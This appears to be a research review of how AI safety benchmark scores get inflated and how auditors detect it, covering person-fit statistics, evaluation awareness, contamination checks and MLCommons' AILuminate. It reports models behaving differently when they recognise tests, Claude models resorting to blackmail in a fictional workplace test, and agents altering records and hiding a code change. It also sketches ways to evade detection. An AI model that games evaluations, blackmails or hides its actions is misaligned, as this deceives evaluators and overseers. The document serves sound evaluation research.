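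This matters for detection because a person-fit statistic normally relies on the assumption that a test measures one ability. A model that is strict about drugs and relaxed about hacking can have an odd pattern of answers without any trickery. The researchers used only HarmBench's direct requests, 196 of which remained after they removed uninformative items. This excluded the copyright items, which behaved differently from the rest in the audit of HELM Safety.

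### Scoring a pattern of answers

Suppose that a model's estimated ability gives it pass probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on five items, and it passes two of them. If it passes the two easiest, the probability of that exact pattern is

$$0.95 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.308.$$

If it passes the two hardest instead, the probability is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. The count-based score is 40% in both cases.

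With hundreds of items these products become tiny, so statisticians add logarithms instead. If $z_i$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and $p_i$ is the probability of a pass, the log-likelihood of the pattern is

$$\ell = \sum_i \big[z_i \ln p_i + (1-z_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big].$$

This is about −1.18 for the model that passes the two easiest items and −9.90 for the one that passes the two hardest.

A log-likelihood means little without a comparison, because it falls as a test gets longer. The next step is therefore to work out its average $E$ and standard deviation $S$ for a model that really has these pass probabilities:

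$$E = \sum_i \big[p_i \ln p_i + (1-p_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big], \qquad S^2 = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\left(\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^2.$$

The person-fit statistic is $l_z = (\ell - E)/S$. Here $E$ is −2.04 and $S$ is 1.26, so $l_z$ is +0.69 for the first pattern and −6.24 for the second. A very negative value means the model passed items it was expected to fail, failed items it was expected to pass, or both.

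The next step is to choose a cutoff for $l_z$. If $l_z$ followed a standard normal distribution, 10% of honest test-takers would fall below −1.28. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026), citing earlier work by Snijders, explains that it does not when ability is itself an estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating $l_z$ for 171 models under ordinary conditions. A tenth of them scored −0.87 or lower, so they used that as the cutoff and accepted a false-positive rate of 10%.

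### Telling models to be cautious

The researchers then told models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every item in some runs, only to the category where the model was weakest in others, and only when a particular cue appeared in the rest. They used three wordings of each instruction, with ten or eleven runs per wording.

The paper calls this sandbagging. The word usually means doing badly on purpose, but here the models made themselves look safer than they were, which is also what a developer inflating a safety score would want.

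| Where the model was more cautious | Runs flagged by person-fit | Rise in estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category | 28 of 31 (90%) | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| Only on a cue | 29 of 30 (97%) | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| Everywhere | 11 of 31 (35%) | 1.69 (median) |

Person-fit detects selective caution well because the model refuses requests it would normally answer while still answering others that most models refuse more readily. A model that becomes more cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary but stricter model.

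A second test estimates the model's ability again from 40 items and compares the result with an earlier estimate. On an item with a discrimination of 1, a rise in ability of 1.69 would lift a 50% chance of passing to 84%, whereas a rise of 0.3 would lift it only to 57%. The second test flagged 84% of the runs in which models were cautious everywhere. Together, the two tests detected 94% to 97% of the runs of each kind.

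The second test needs a reliable earlier estimate for the same model. It can't distinguish feigned caution from a real improvement between versions, and it doesn't help if the developer trained on the benchmark before anyone measured the model.

A third test compares a model's answers with stored answers to the same items. It identified 13 of 14 distinct models and detected a change in one online service's behaviour. On one benchmark, the service's judged results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of the items, while ordinary variation would have explained about 2%. An outsider could use this test to check whether a company is selling the same version of a model that the company tested.

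The detection rates are promising but imprecise. With 28 detections in 31 runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 75% and 97%, and the uncertainty is greater if the same few models supplied the runs for all three wordings. Using both tests produces at least as many false alarms as using person-fit alone.

If selective behaviour is rare, even a 10% false-positive rate can make most flags false. If five of 100 models behave selectively, an auditor using person-fit would flag four or five of them, plus nine or ten of the other 95, so about two thirds of the flags would be false. A flag is a reason to look at a model more closely, but it doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive.

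The main limitation is that the researchers instructed the models instead of training them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to vary its answers more cleverly might be harder to catch. A developer that knew the published item difficulties could also train a model to fail a few hard items so that its pattern of answers looked normal.

### Why fixing easy items looks normal

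In the example with five items, passing the easiest and failing the hardest gave the highest possible $l_z$. Selective effort on easy items pushes a model towards that pattern, so a check that flags only low values won't detect it.

The hypothetical test with 80 easy items and 20 hard ones shows how misleading the alarm could be. Suppose all the items discriminate equally well and, before any new work, the model has a 70% chance of passing each easy item and a 30% chance of passing each hard one. The item difficulties stay fixed, and the model's ability is estimated again from each new total score.

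| State of the model | Passed (easy, hard) | Expected at its new ability (easy, hard) | $l_z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 56, 6 | 56, 6 | 0 |
| After fixing 24 easy items | 80, 6 | 73, 13 | +2.0 |
| After fixing 6 hard items | 56, 12 | 61, 7 | −1.7 |
| After training on a random half of the items | 68, 13 | 70, 11 | −0.5 |

With a cutoff of −0.87, the alarm flags only the developer that fixed the hard items, even though that developer reduced the danger most and raised its value-weighted score by 21 points. The developer that fixed 24 easy items and no hard ones passes by a wide margin.

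An auditor could add a second alarm for unusually high $l_z$ values. The model with the easy fixes has an $l_z$ of +2.0, which is high enough to stand out. It passes only 6 of the hard items, while a model that passes 86 items in total would normally pass about 13 of them. But general safety training could also produce a high value if it happens to fix easy failures first. The experiment tested only the low alarm, so nobody knows how well a high one would work on real models.

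Training on familiar items is more likely to trigger the low alarm, because a model can learn the answer to a hard item while still failing easier items it hasn't seen. In the table, the model learned to pass a random half of the items, but its $l_z$ fell only to −0.5. This was not low enough to trigger the alarm, partly because the test has only two levels of difficulty. If the 100 items were evenly spaced in difficulty, with the model's initial chance of passing them ranging from 98% to 2%, the same training would lower $l_z$ to about −4.

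### When every developer trains on the same items

If every developer trains on the same public items, even that signal can disappear. The items' estimated difficulties fall, so the fitted probability of a pass rises for every model and no model's pass looks surprising.

An auditor can't simply reuse difficulty figures from another study either. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) analysed HarmBench with a different group of models, and they warn that their figures are specific to that group.

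The cutoff has the same weakness. HarmBench has been public since 2024, and some of the 171 models used to set the cutoff may have trained on its requests. If they did, their odd patterns would have helped define what counts as normal.

An auditor could instead keep the difficulties estimated from models released before the benchmark. If newer models then passed many of its hard items but failed comparable easy ones, that would be suspicious. But developers' priorities also change. If they all started working on cyberattacks, for example, newer models would do unexpectedly well on the cyberattack items without having seen any of them.

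### Too few models, and too many relatives

Item response theory was developed for exams that thousands of people take. Safety benchmarks have many items and few test-takers, so its estimates can be unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked this by splitting their models into two halves. The 25 HarmBench items that discriminated best in one half kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination in the other. The figure rose to 76% after they added assumptions that rule out extreme values, but the pass probabilities behind every $l_z$ still contain errors.

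With a smaller group, the method can fail entirely. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes an attempt to fit the two-parameter model to 15 language models. The calculation did not converge, and its ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1, when most would normally fall between about −3 and 3. The paper cites the usual advice to have at least 200 test-takers. A regulator comparing a dozen models would therefore have to rely on item difficulties that someone else had estimated.

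The 192 models come close to that number, but they aren't independent of one another. Alibaba made 36 of them, and Mistral, OpenAI and Google together made another 52. Models from one company often share training data, and some are only slightly updated versions of others. An unusual model from a company with only one or two models in the sample could look suspicious just because the sample includes few or no related models.

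Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied such problems in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They simulated data based on six benchmarks and compared four ways of fitting the statistical models under 18,000 conditions. The classical methods were sometimes impractical on large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle the size, but gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models or when their abilities weren't normally distributed.

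This criticism applies only partly to the person-fit experiment, which used a classical method and a manageable number of items. The researchers also set their cutoff using real models, so they didn't need $l_z$ to follow its theoretical distribution. But the sample included several large families of models, so abilities may well form clusters, and the experiment doesn't show how much that distorts the estimates of item difficulty.

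All of these checks require item-level answers. *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a science of AI evaluation requires such data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues released their item-level data, but outsiders can't calculate a person-fit statistic for most of the private tests in system cards.

### Models that notice tests

In the experiment, the models were cautious because the researchers told them to be. A model could also change its behaviour without any instruction if it recognised a test.

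Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, which would be 50% by guessing. The results ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

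The exact ranking is less certain because it depends partly on which models wrote the replies in the real conversations. Every model tended to take replies by one Claude model as signs of real use. Direct questions also show only what a model can recognise when prompted. It may not think about this unprompted or act on it, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on awareness.

Some evidence suggests that hints about testing change models' behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open models on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests and 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response. A public benchmark that looks like a test could therefore make these models appear safer than they are in ordinary use.

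But compliance fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said that the situation was real. The models may have become more careful whenever a prompt suggested that their answer mattered, so the earlier drop isn't good evidence that they behave well only when they think someone is testing them.

Some apparent awareness of being tested is also just recognition of a format. Nayan and colleagues used prompts that separated the style of a benchmark from its purpose. Two models that had distinguished tests from real use fairly well then did about as well as guessing, apparently because they had only learned what benchmark questions look like.

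A model that notices it is being tested can also behave worse, for example if it concludes that a simulated action will have no consequences. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different ways of thinking about a test affect behaviour differently, so a single rate of awareness isn't a reliable guide to it.

A model that became more cautious in every test would be hard to catch with either of the main methods in the person-fit experiment. Its pattern of answers would look normal because its caution would be uniform. The comparison with its past ability would also find nothing if the earlier estimate came from a test the model had recognised. Detecting the change would require comparing its test results with its behaviour in real use, as OpenAI does after releasing a model.

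### Comparing old items with new ones

A simpler check is to write new items that match the old ones and see whether the model does worse on them. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI did this with GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new school maths problems in the style of GSM8K. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the time did about as well on both.

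The new items might just be harder. One solution is to give both sets to a reference model that hasn't seen either, and subtract its drop from the drop of the model being tested:

$$D = (\text{old}_m - \text{new}_m) - (\text{old}_r - \text{new}_r).$$

If a model scores 98% on the old items and 86% on the new ones, while the reference model scores 70% and 64%, then $D$ is 12 − 6 = 6 points. Familiarity with the old items probably raised the model's score on them, though comparing a very strong model with a much weaker one gives only a rough estimate.

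In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) tested this kind of correction on four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. They used models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test items. After the correction, one group of these models scored 18.7 points higher on the original items than on reworded ones. Models trained only on the benchmark's legitimate practice questions showed almost no difference.

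On one benchmark, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded items. Without the reference model to correct for this, all of them would have looked as if they had trained on the test.

Comparing a model's scores on original and reworded items doesn't always detect selective behaviour. Some models had trained on the reworded versions, so they did no better on the originals and passed the check. Completely new items exposed these models, because they scored 33.4 points higher on the reworded items than on the new ones.

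Xiao and Cheng then compared 47 public models. The original and reworded items ranked them almost identically, with a correlation of 0.997. Both the reworded and the new items suggested that a model had an unusual advantage in only three of 188 combinations of model and benchmark. This is good evidence that familiarity rarely changed the order of those models, which are mostly from 2024 or earlier.

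This doesn't show that the models' scores were accurate, because the method compares models with one another and can't detect an advantage that all of them share. Item response theory has the same problem when every developer trains on the same items. A benchmark could rank models correctly while making every one of them look safer than it is, which would matter more to a regulator than to a customer choosing between two models.

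### New items in safety tests

Evidence from safety tests is thinner. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports that one safety filter's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones. The new prompts weren't matched for difficulty, so familiarity with the public prompts may explain only part of the drop.

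A more informative case comes from Anthropic's training of its own Claude models, which sometimes resorted to blackmail in a test set in a fictional workplace. *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on very similar scenarios significantly reduced the blackmail rate but didn't improve results on a separate assessment that the training didn't target. Anthropic describes such training as risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

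The blackmail rate did fall, but this was little evidence of how the model behaved elsewhere. Anthropic ran the second assessment itself and published the disappointing result, so it wasn't trying to hide this. It also found that other training, including on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, improved behaviour in situations very different from the tests, so training aimed at a safety problem can produce more than a narrow gain.

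The separate assessment didn't include a matched set of new items, so it can't be used to calculate a figure like $D$. Anthropic's alignment blog also describes a search through new simulated workplaces, done after the company had made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. The search found agents altering records and hiding a code change. The researchers were looking for failures, so those examples don't show how common such failures are.

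Familiarity can even lower a safety score. Henselmans and Libert (2026), in *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, compared a published safety prompt with other prompts that had the same meaning. Qwen 3 and Llama 3 broke the rules significantly more often on the published wording and on equivalents of about the same length, possibly because the models had read examples of the bad behaviour along with the prompt. A gap between scores on old and new items is a sign that the old score is unreliable, but testers have to check whether it is too high or too low.

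Small gaps between scores on old and new items are hard to measure. If a model passes about 90% of the items in each set of 200, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points either way, even if the two sets are perfectly matched. Detecting a gap of 2 or 3 points would require well over a thousand items in each set.

Testing on new items also detects only one of the two main ways to inflate a safety score. A model that memorised the public items will do worse on new ones. But if a developer trained its model to handle every kind of easy request and ignored the hard ones, the model will pass the new easy items too, and a matched set will give it the same high score. Testers would have to report results for easy and hard items separately to detect this. Once the new items are public, developers can also train on them.

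## AILuminate and the use of hidden test questions

Developers can train on any test question once it is public, so one remedy is to keep some questions secret. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and researchers, does this with 12,000 prompts in AILuminate, its safety test for chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic also keep test prompts private, but they use them on their own models, while MLCommons grades many companies' models on the same secret set.

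### From an open draft to a hidden test

Anyone could download all the test prompts in the first version of the benchmark. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) described 43,090 prompts that they had built from templates, covering seven of 13 planned hazards. They anonymised the models they tested and told readers not to use the results to judge safety.

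Vidgen and colleagues also explained why later versions would probably be less open. Public prompts could end up in training data by accident, or a developer could deliberately tune a model to them. The group considered hiding a random portion of the prompts, hiding certain types, or delaying publication by perhaps six months. They accepted that secrecy could reduce trust and make it harder for others to learn from the test.

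Version 1.0 of AILuminate, released at the end of 2024, keeps a random portion of its test prompts hidden. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 hazards. Five involve physical harm: suicide and self-harm, violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas, sex-related crimes and the sexual exploitation of children. Another five are hate, defamation, non-violent crimes, and violations of privacy and of intellectual property. The last two, specialised advice and sexual content, depend on the context. Three suppliers wrote new prompts for all 12 hazards. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, they produced more than twice as many as one test needed. MLCommons then drew a practice set and an official set at random from the same pool, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard, and kept other prompts in reserve.

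The prompts imitate two kinds of user. A naive user asks outright for something harmful, and a more knowledgeable one adds a misleading excuse, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. Each conversation is a single question and answer.

MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes four ways to run the test.

| Test | Prompts | Judge | Can developers read the prompts? | Can they publish the result? |
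|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Open-source model | Yes, as can anyone | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Open-source model | Yes, on request | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' private judge | Yes, on request | No |
| Official | 12,000 | MLCommons' private judge | No | Yes |

The same page describes the demo prompts as a sample of the official test, which would mean that a tenth of the secret set is public. This is probably a mistake, because Ghosh and colleagues and MLCommons's launch announcement both say the demo prompts come from the practice set.

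MLCommons added a French test in February 2025 as v1.1 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025). MLCommons still calls the safety test v1.0 on its main page for the benchmark. It also lists a draft jailbreak test, v0.5, and Chinese and Hindi versions in development there.

### How a system gets its grade

The private judge consists of several language models, some of which MLCommons trained on answers that had each been labelled by three people. Human raters check a small share of its verdicts. MLCommons keeps secret both the choice of models and the rule for combining their verdicts, to guard against gaming. A developer who had the judge could use it to block every answer it would mark as a violation, and so get a perfect score from a system that was not perfectly safe.

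A system's score $S$ is the percentage of its answers that break the rules, so lower is better. MLCommons divides this by the score of a reference system:

$$S^* = \frac{S}{S_{\text{ref}}}.$$

AILuminate's reference score is the worse of the scores of the two safest systems with openly available weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. The other grades depend on the ratio of a system's violation rate to this reference, but "Excellent" requires a violation rate of at most 0.1%, or 12 violations in 12,000 answers. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", above 0.5 but below 1.5 earns "Good", from 1.5 to just under 3 earns "Fair", and 3 or more earns "Poor".

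An English results page from MLCommons, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, lists 15 systems, mostly from 2024. Four were graded Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. One of the Very Good systems was Gemma 2 9B, a Google model small enough to help set the reference. It must therefore have had no more than half the violation rate of the next safest small open model. If other small models become as safe, the reference will become stricter, and a system could drop a grade without changing.

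The judge's errors can also change grades. MLCommons designed it to miss as few violations as possible, which leads to many false alarms. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this mostly cancels out, because the judge treats the reference systems in the same way. But false alarms still push the ratio towards 1. Suppose the judge catches every violation and also flags 1% of safe answers. A system with a true violation rate of 1% scores 1.99%, and a reference with a true rate of 2% scores 2.98%. The true ratio is 0.5, which is Very Good, but the measured ratio is 0.67, which is only Good.

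With that judge, even a system that never broke a rule would get about 120 false alarms, ten times the limit for Excellent. Plain refusals are probably the easiest safe answers to recognise, so an over-cautious judge may mark them safe more often than careful, useful replies. The test has no penalty for over-refusal, so a system that refused every prompt should score extremely well.

### Rules for developers

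MLCommons tries to discourage blanket refusal through its rules instead. Developers may not study the topics in a hazard category and tune a system to selectively refuse questions about them. More generally, MLCommons discourages any technique that raises the score without a matching gain in safety.

The rules also require an advertised system to have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the one tested, so a company can't earn a grade with a cautious version and sell a looser one. Results must carry a version number, and developers must label results from retired versions as obsolete. A developer that breaks the rules, even by accident, risks a public correction and a permanent ban for the system.

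The rule about a changed system is fairly easy to enforce, because MLCommons can retest the system, which it says it does periodically. The rule about selective refusal is much harder to enforce, because the benchmark is meant to encourage developers to train their models to refuse requests for weapons. Only a model's behaviour on harmless chemistry questions would show that its developer had gone too far. MLCommons relies on unspecified technical measures and periodic declarations by developers for evidence.

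Ghosh and colleagues include a checklist of the safeguards that v1.0 did and didn't have. The licence for the practice prompts forbids training on them, but MLCommons didn't back this up with signed agreements. It also didn't add "canaries" to the practice prompts. Canaries are distinctive strings that a tester can later look for in a model to find out whether it trained on the prompts. MLCommons didn't search the internet for leaked prompts either.

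### Memorised prompts, familiar style and easy requests

Because the official prompts are hidden, developers can't train a model to pass by memorising them. But the practice prompts come from the same suppliers, cover the same hazards and imitate the same two types of user, so a model that learns to handle the style of the practice prompts will also do better on the official test.

Whether that is a fault depends on how far the improvement extends. Carmakers that strengthened only the driver's side had prepared for exactly the crash the laboratory ran. AILuminate gives developers a reason to make their models safe across the whole pool of prompts, which is better than preparing for a known list, but no similar reason to deal with long conversations or expert attackers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that several leading models earned Good or Very Good grades in ordinary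 use, while every model tested was less safe when the prompts included jailbreaks. A good grade is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles requests outside the pool, though the drop in safety isn't a sign of tuning to the test, because jailbreaks would make almost any model less safe.

Hidden prompts don't stop a developer from fixing easy requests and leaving hard ones. Suppose half of the official prompts come from the naive user and half from the knowledgeable one. A model breaks the rules on 2% of the first half and 4% of the second, so it scores 3%. The developer then fixes every naive request and none of the others, and the score falls to 2%. If the reference is also at 2%, the grade rises from Fair to Good, although the model is as easy to fool with an excuse as before. Separate grades for each kind of user would reveal this, and Ghosh and colleagues mention them as a possible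 improvement.

Specialised advice is another area where scores are easy to improve. The judge accepts medical, legal, financial or electoral advice with a suitable disclaimer anywhere in the answer, without checking whether the advice is correct. If a system fails 10% of these prompts and 2% of all the others, adding disclaimers could cut its overall failure rate from 2.7% to 1.8%. The disclaimers would work as well on hidden prompts as on public ones. They may help users, but they are a much smaller achievement than a comparable improvement on weapons or self-harm.

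### One neglected hazard

The grades for each hazard are a better defence against this kind of selective effort. In the overall score, every hazard has 1,000 prompts and therefore the same weight, so a model can fail seriously on one hazard and still score well if it does well on the other eleven.

Suppose the reference scores 2% on every hazard. A system scores 0.5% on eleven of them and 6% on indiscriminate weapons. Its overall score is

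$$\frac{11 \times 0.5 + 6}{12} = 0.96\%,$$

which is less than half of the reference's 2%, so its overall grade is Very Good. Its grade on weapons is Poor, because 6% is three times the reference. A buyer who looked only at the top line would miss the failure, and MLCommons lets companies advertise the overall grade on its own.

Sorting answers by hazard isn't always accurate either. MLCommons files every violation under the hazard of the prompt, even if the answer causes another kind of harm. An answer to a defamation prompt that explained how to commit fraud would count against the defamation grade.

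### Choosing the best of many versions

A company can also improve its published score by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best result. The clearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a capability ranking based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test several private versions there and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

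Trying 27 versions would raise the best score even if all of them were equally good, because some would be luckier than others. The luckiest of 27 independent results is on average about two standard errors better than the truth. If every version truly violated AILuminate's rules 2% of the time, the standard error over 12,000 prompts would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{12{,}000}} = 0.13\%,$$

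so the best official score would be about 1.74%. Versions of one model tend to fail the same prompts, which would make the effect smaller. A test this large is thus fairly resistant to lucky runs, though 0.26 points could still change a grade near a boundary. Each hazard has only 1,000 prompts, so luck matters over three times as much there.

MLCommons doesn't offer the official test on demand, but its checklist shows that v1.0 had no strict limit on how many times a developer could take it. MLCommons also invites developers to keep taking the practice test until their model is ready. These repeated practice attempts do limited harm, because luck on the practice prompts doesn't carry over to the official ones. If a developer picks the luckiest of 27 equally good versions, that version will again score about 2% on the official prompts, while a version that is really better will keep its advantage.

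A developer can also avoid a bad result by keeping its system out of the benchmark. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* names systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that qualified for testing but don't appear in the results. Their makers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave them out. This doesn't show that the systems would have done badly, but if companies can withdraw, the published grades may make the industry's systems look safer than they are. Naming the absent systems at least lets readers know that the results are incomplete.

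### Comparing practice and official scores

Comparing scores on the practice and official sets would be an unusually good check for familiarity with the questions. In the earlier comparisons of old and new questions, researchers had to allow for the new ones being harder. The two AILuminate sets are about equally hard because their questions were chosen at random from a single pool. The online practice test also uses the same judge as the official one.

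However, MLCommons doesn't let anyone publicly compare practice and official scores. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit publishing practice results, and its public results pages show official grades. The ban sensibly stops companies from advertising scores on prompts they have already studied, but it also prevents honest developers from showing that their practice and official scores agree.

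MLCommons could solve this by publishing both the practice and official scores itself. Suppose a system broke the rules on 1% of practice prompts and 2% of official ones. With 12,000 prompts in each set, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 0.3 percentage points, so a one-point gap would be strong evidence that familiarity with the practice prompts had helped. The gap wouldn't show whether the developer had trained on those prompts deliberately or collected them by accident.

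A gap of zero would be weaker evidence, because training on the general style of the prompts, or fixing only the easy ones, would improve both scores equally. The two sets may also contain variants of the same prompt, since suppliers could write several as long as they weren't essentially the same. If an official prompt has three other variants, and each had an even chance of being put in the practice set, the chance that at least one was is 87.5%. A model that had memorised the practice prompts might then do well on the official ones too, and the gap would understate the effect of memorisation. Keeping all variants of a prompt in the same set would prevent this.

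### BenchRisk's rating of AILuminate

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users and 196 measures against them. Its rating system, BenchRisk, is meant to measure how well benchmarks resist these problems, and gives each of 26 benchmarks five scores from 0 to 100. The most relevant score here is longevity, which covers threats that grow over time, such as leaks, training on the test and unlimited attempts.

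Each failure has a severity $s$ between 0 and 1, and BenchRisk assumes at first that it is certain to happen. If measure $m$ reduces its likelihood by a share $a_m$ and its severity by a share $b_m$, the benchmark earns

$$s - s\prod_m (1-a_m)(1-b_m)$$

points before the total is put on the 100-point scale. Unlimited attempts, for example, have a severity of 0.8. AILuminate refuses testing on demand, which McGregor and colleagues judge to cut the likelihood by 0.7, so it earns 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.56 points.

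| Benchmark | What it tests | Longevity score |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate v1.0 | Chatbot safety, with hidden prompts | 75 |
| ARC-AGI-Private | Abstract puzzles, with hidden items | 52 |
| MLCommons v0.5 | Chatbot safety, all prompts public | 21 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Harmful requests | 5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0 |

No other benchmark scored above 28, and six scored zero. AnthropicRedTeam and BBQ both belong to HELM Safety, so two fifths of that suite's average comes from datasets with almost none of these protections. McGregor and colleagues don't attribute low scores to incompetence. Academic researchers usually publish their test items so that others can repeat the work, but this shortens the time a benchmark stays useful.

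AILuminate's first place should be discounted somewhat, because six of BenchRisk's eleven authors are also listed on the AILuminate v1.0 paper, and BenchRisk began as a list of problems that MLCommons researchers had met while building v0.5 and v1.0. A checklist made this way will naturally include the safeguards that AILuminate adopted. McGregor and colleagues mark the benchmarks they helped create and acknowledge that the method may favour those they scored first. They also note that they probably overlooked some faults that only the later benchmarks have, which would bias the results in the other direction.

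The scores also depend heavily on judgement. When five of the researchers separately scored BBQ, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 measures. BenchRisk doesn't require benchmark makers to provide evidence that they follow the practices they claim. To test whether high longevity delays saturation, McGregor and colleagues could compare only seven benchmarks, which they admit is far too few. The difference between 75 and 21 is still believable, because MLCommons clearly added protections between the two versions, but the score counts precautions and doesn't show whether anyone has gamed the test.

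### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check the hidden prompts for mistakes. MLCommons had 15 volunteers check 30 to 50 prompts each for realism, in four languages, so they saw at most 750 of the many thousands it had bought. The public demo set helps somewhat. If critics found that 5% of its 1,200 prompts were faulty, about 5% of the official prompts would probably be faulty too, give or take 1.2 percentage points. But the critics couldn't tell which official prompts were faulty, or whether the faults favoured a particular company.

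Hidden prompts also gradually become less secret with use. MLCommons gives the official test through an online connection to the system, so a company that runs its own model receives all 12,000 prompts and could record them. MLCommons recognises this danger in its checklist. It can forbid recording but would have trouble detecting it.

Scores can leak information about hidden questions even if nobody sees them. A developer who changes a system, checks its score and keeps only the changes that raise it will slowly fit the system to the hidden items. McGregor and colleagues report that competitors ran about 10,000 evaluations on ARC-AGI's private puzzles over four years, and that the organisers now suspect overfitting. ARC-AGI-Private nevertheless has BenchRisk's second-highest longevity score.

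Hiding the prompts also requires trust in whoever holds them. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations whose people have worked on the benchmark, and MLCommons has graded models from all five. Companies that sponsored v1.0 could also choose to have their systems included in the first results. Taking part in the working group doesn't mean that a company can see the official prompts, and companies might cooperate less with a test that the industry had no part in. But outsiders have to take MLCommons' word that the official prompts are kept from the companies being tested.

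Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission take a stricter view of openness. Their paper, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 110 studies of benchmarks' flaws and concluded that benchmarks should face the same transparency demands as the AI systems they test. They note that the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in regulation, which makes undetected errors more harmful. That role also makes cheating more rewarding, which is a reason to hide the questions. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method in full and hide only the current items and judge, which is close to what MLCommons does.

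### Fresh questions and outside testers

MLCommons can replace official prompts with ones from its reserve and check whether systems do worse on the replacements. If the replacements come from the same original pool, a drop would suggest that the older prompts had leaked. Once the reserve runs out, newly written prompts may differ in difficulty, which would make the comparison harder to interpret. Once it has retired prompts, MLCommons could publish them so that outsiders could check them for errors, since knowing them would no longer help anyone cheat.

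A tester can also write new questions for each system during the test. Ghosh and colleagues describe an early tool from the company PRISM Eval that revises a jailbreak each time it fails. Its success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. Developers can't memorise these prompts in advance, and such a tool searches for hard cases instead of repeating easy ones. But each system faces different questions, so part of any difference between two scores may come from how well the tool attacked each system.

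Government testers can keep more of their work secret because they don't need to publish a ranking. Vidgen and colleagues quote a 2024 statement that the UK's AI Security Institute keeps details of its methods "confidential to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". This secrecy protects against training on the test better than AILuminate's public practice set does, but it also gives outsiders less to check and developers less to learn from a poor result.

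US guidance puts more emphasis on reading what models did. Hamin and Edelman advise evaluators to fix loopholes, review records of test runs for cheating with the help of AI tools, and state clearly in each task what is allowed. They also want everyone who uses a benchmark to give models the same tools and restrictions, so that results are comparable. Their advice is preliminary and concerns agents, which can search for answers or tamper with a grader in ways that a chatbot answering one question can't. But reviewing models' answers to AILuminate would also be useful, since a reader would quickly notice a model that refused everything or attached the same disclaimer to all its advice.
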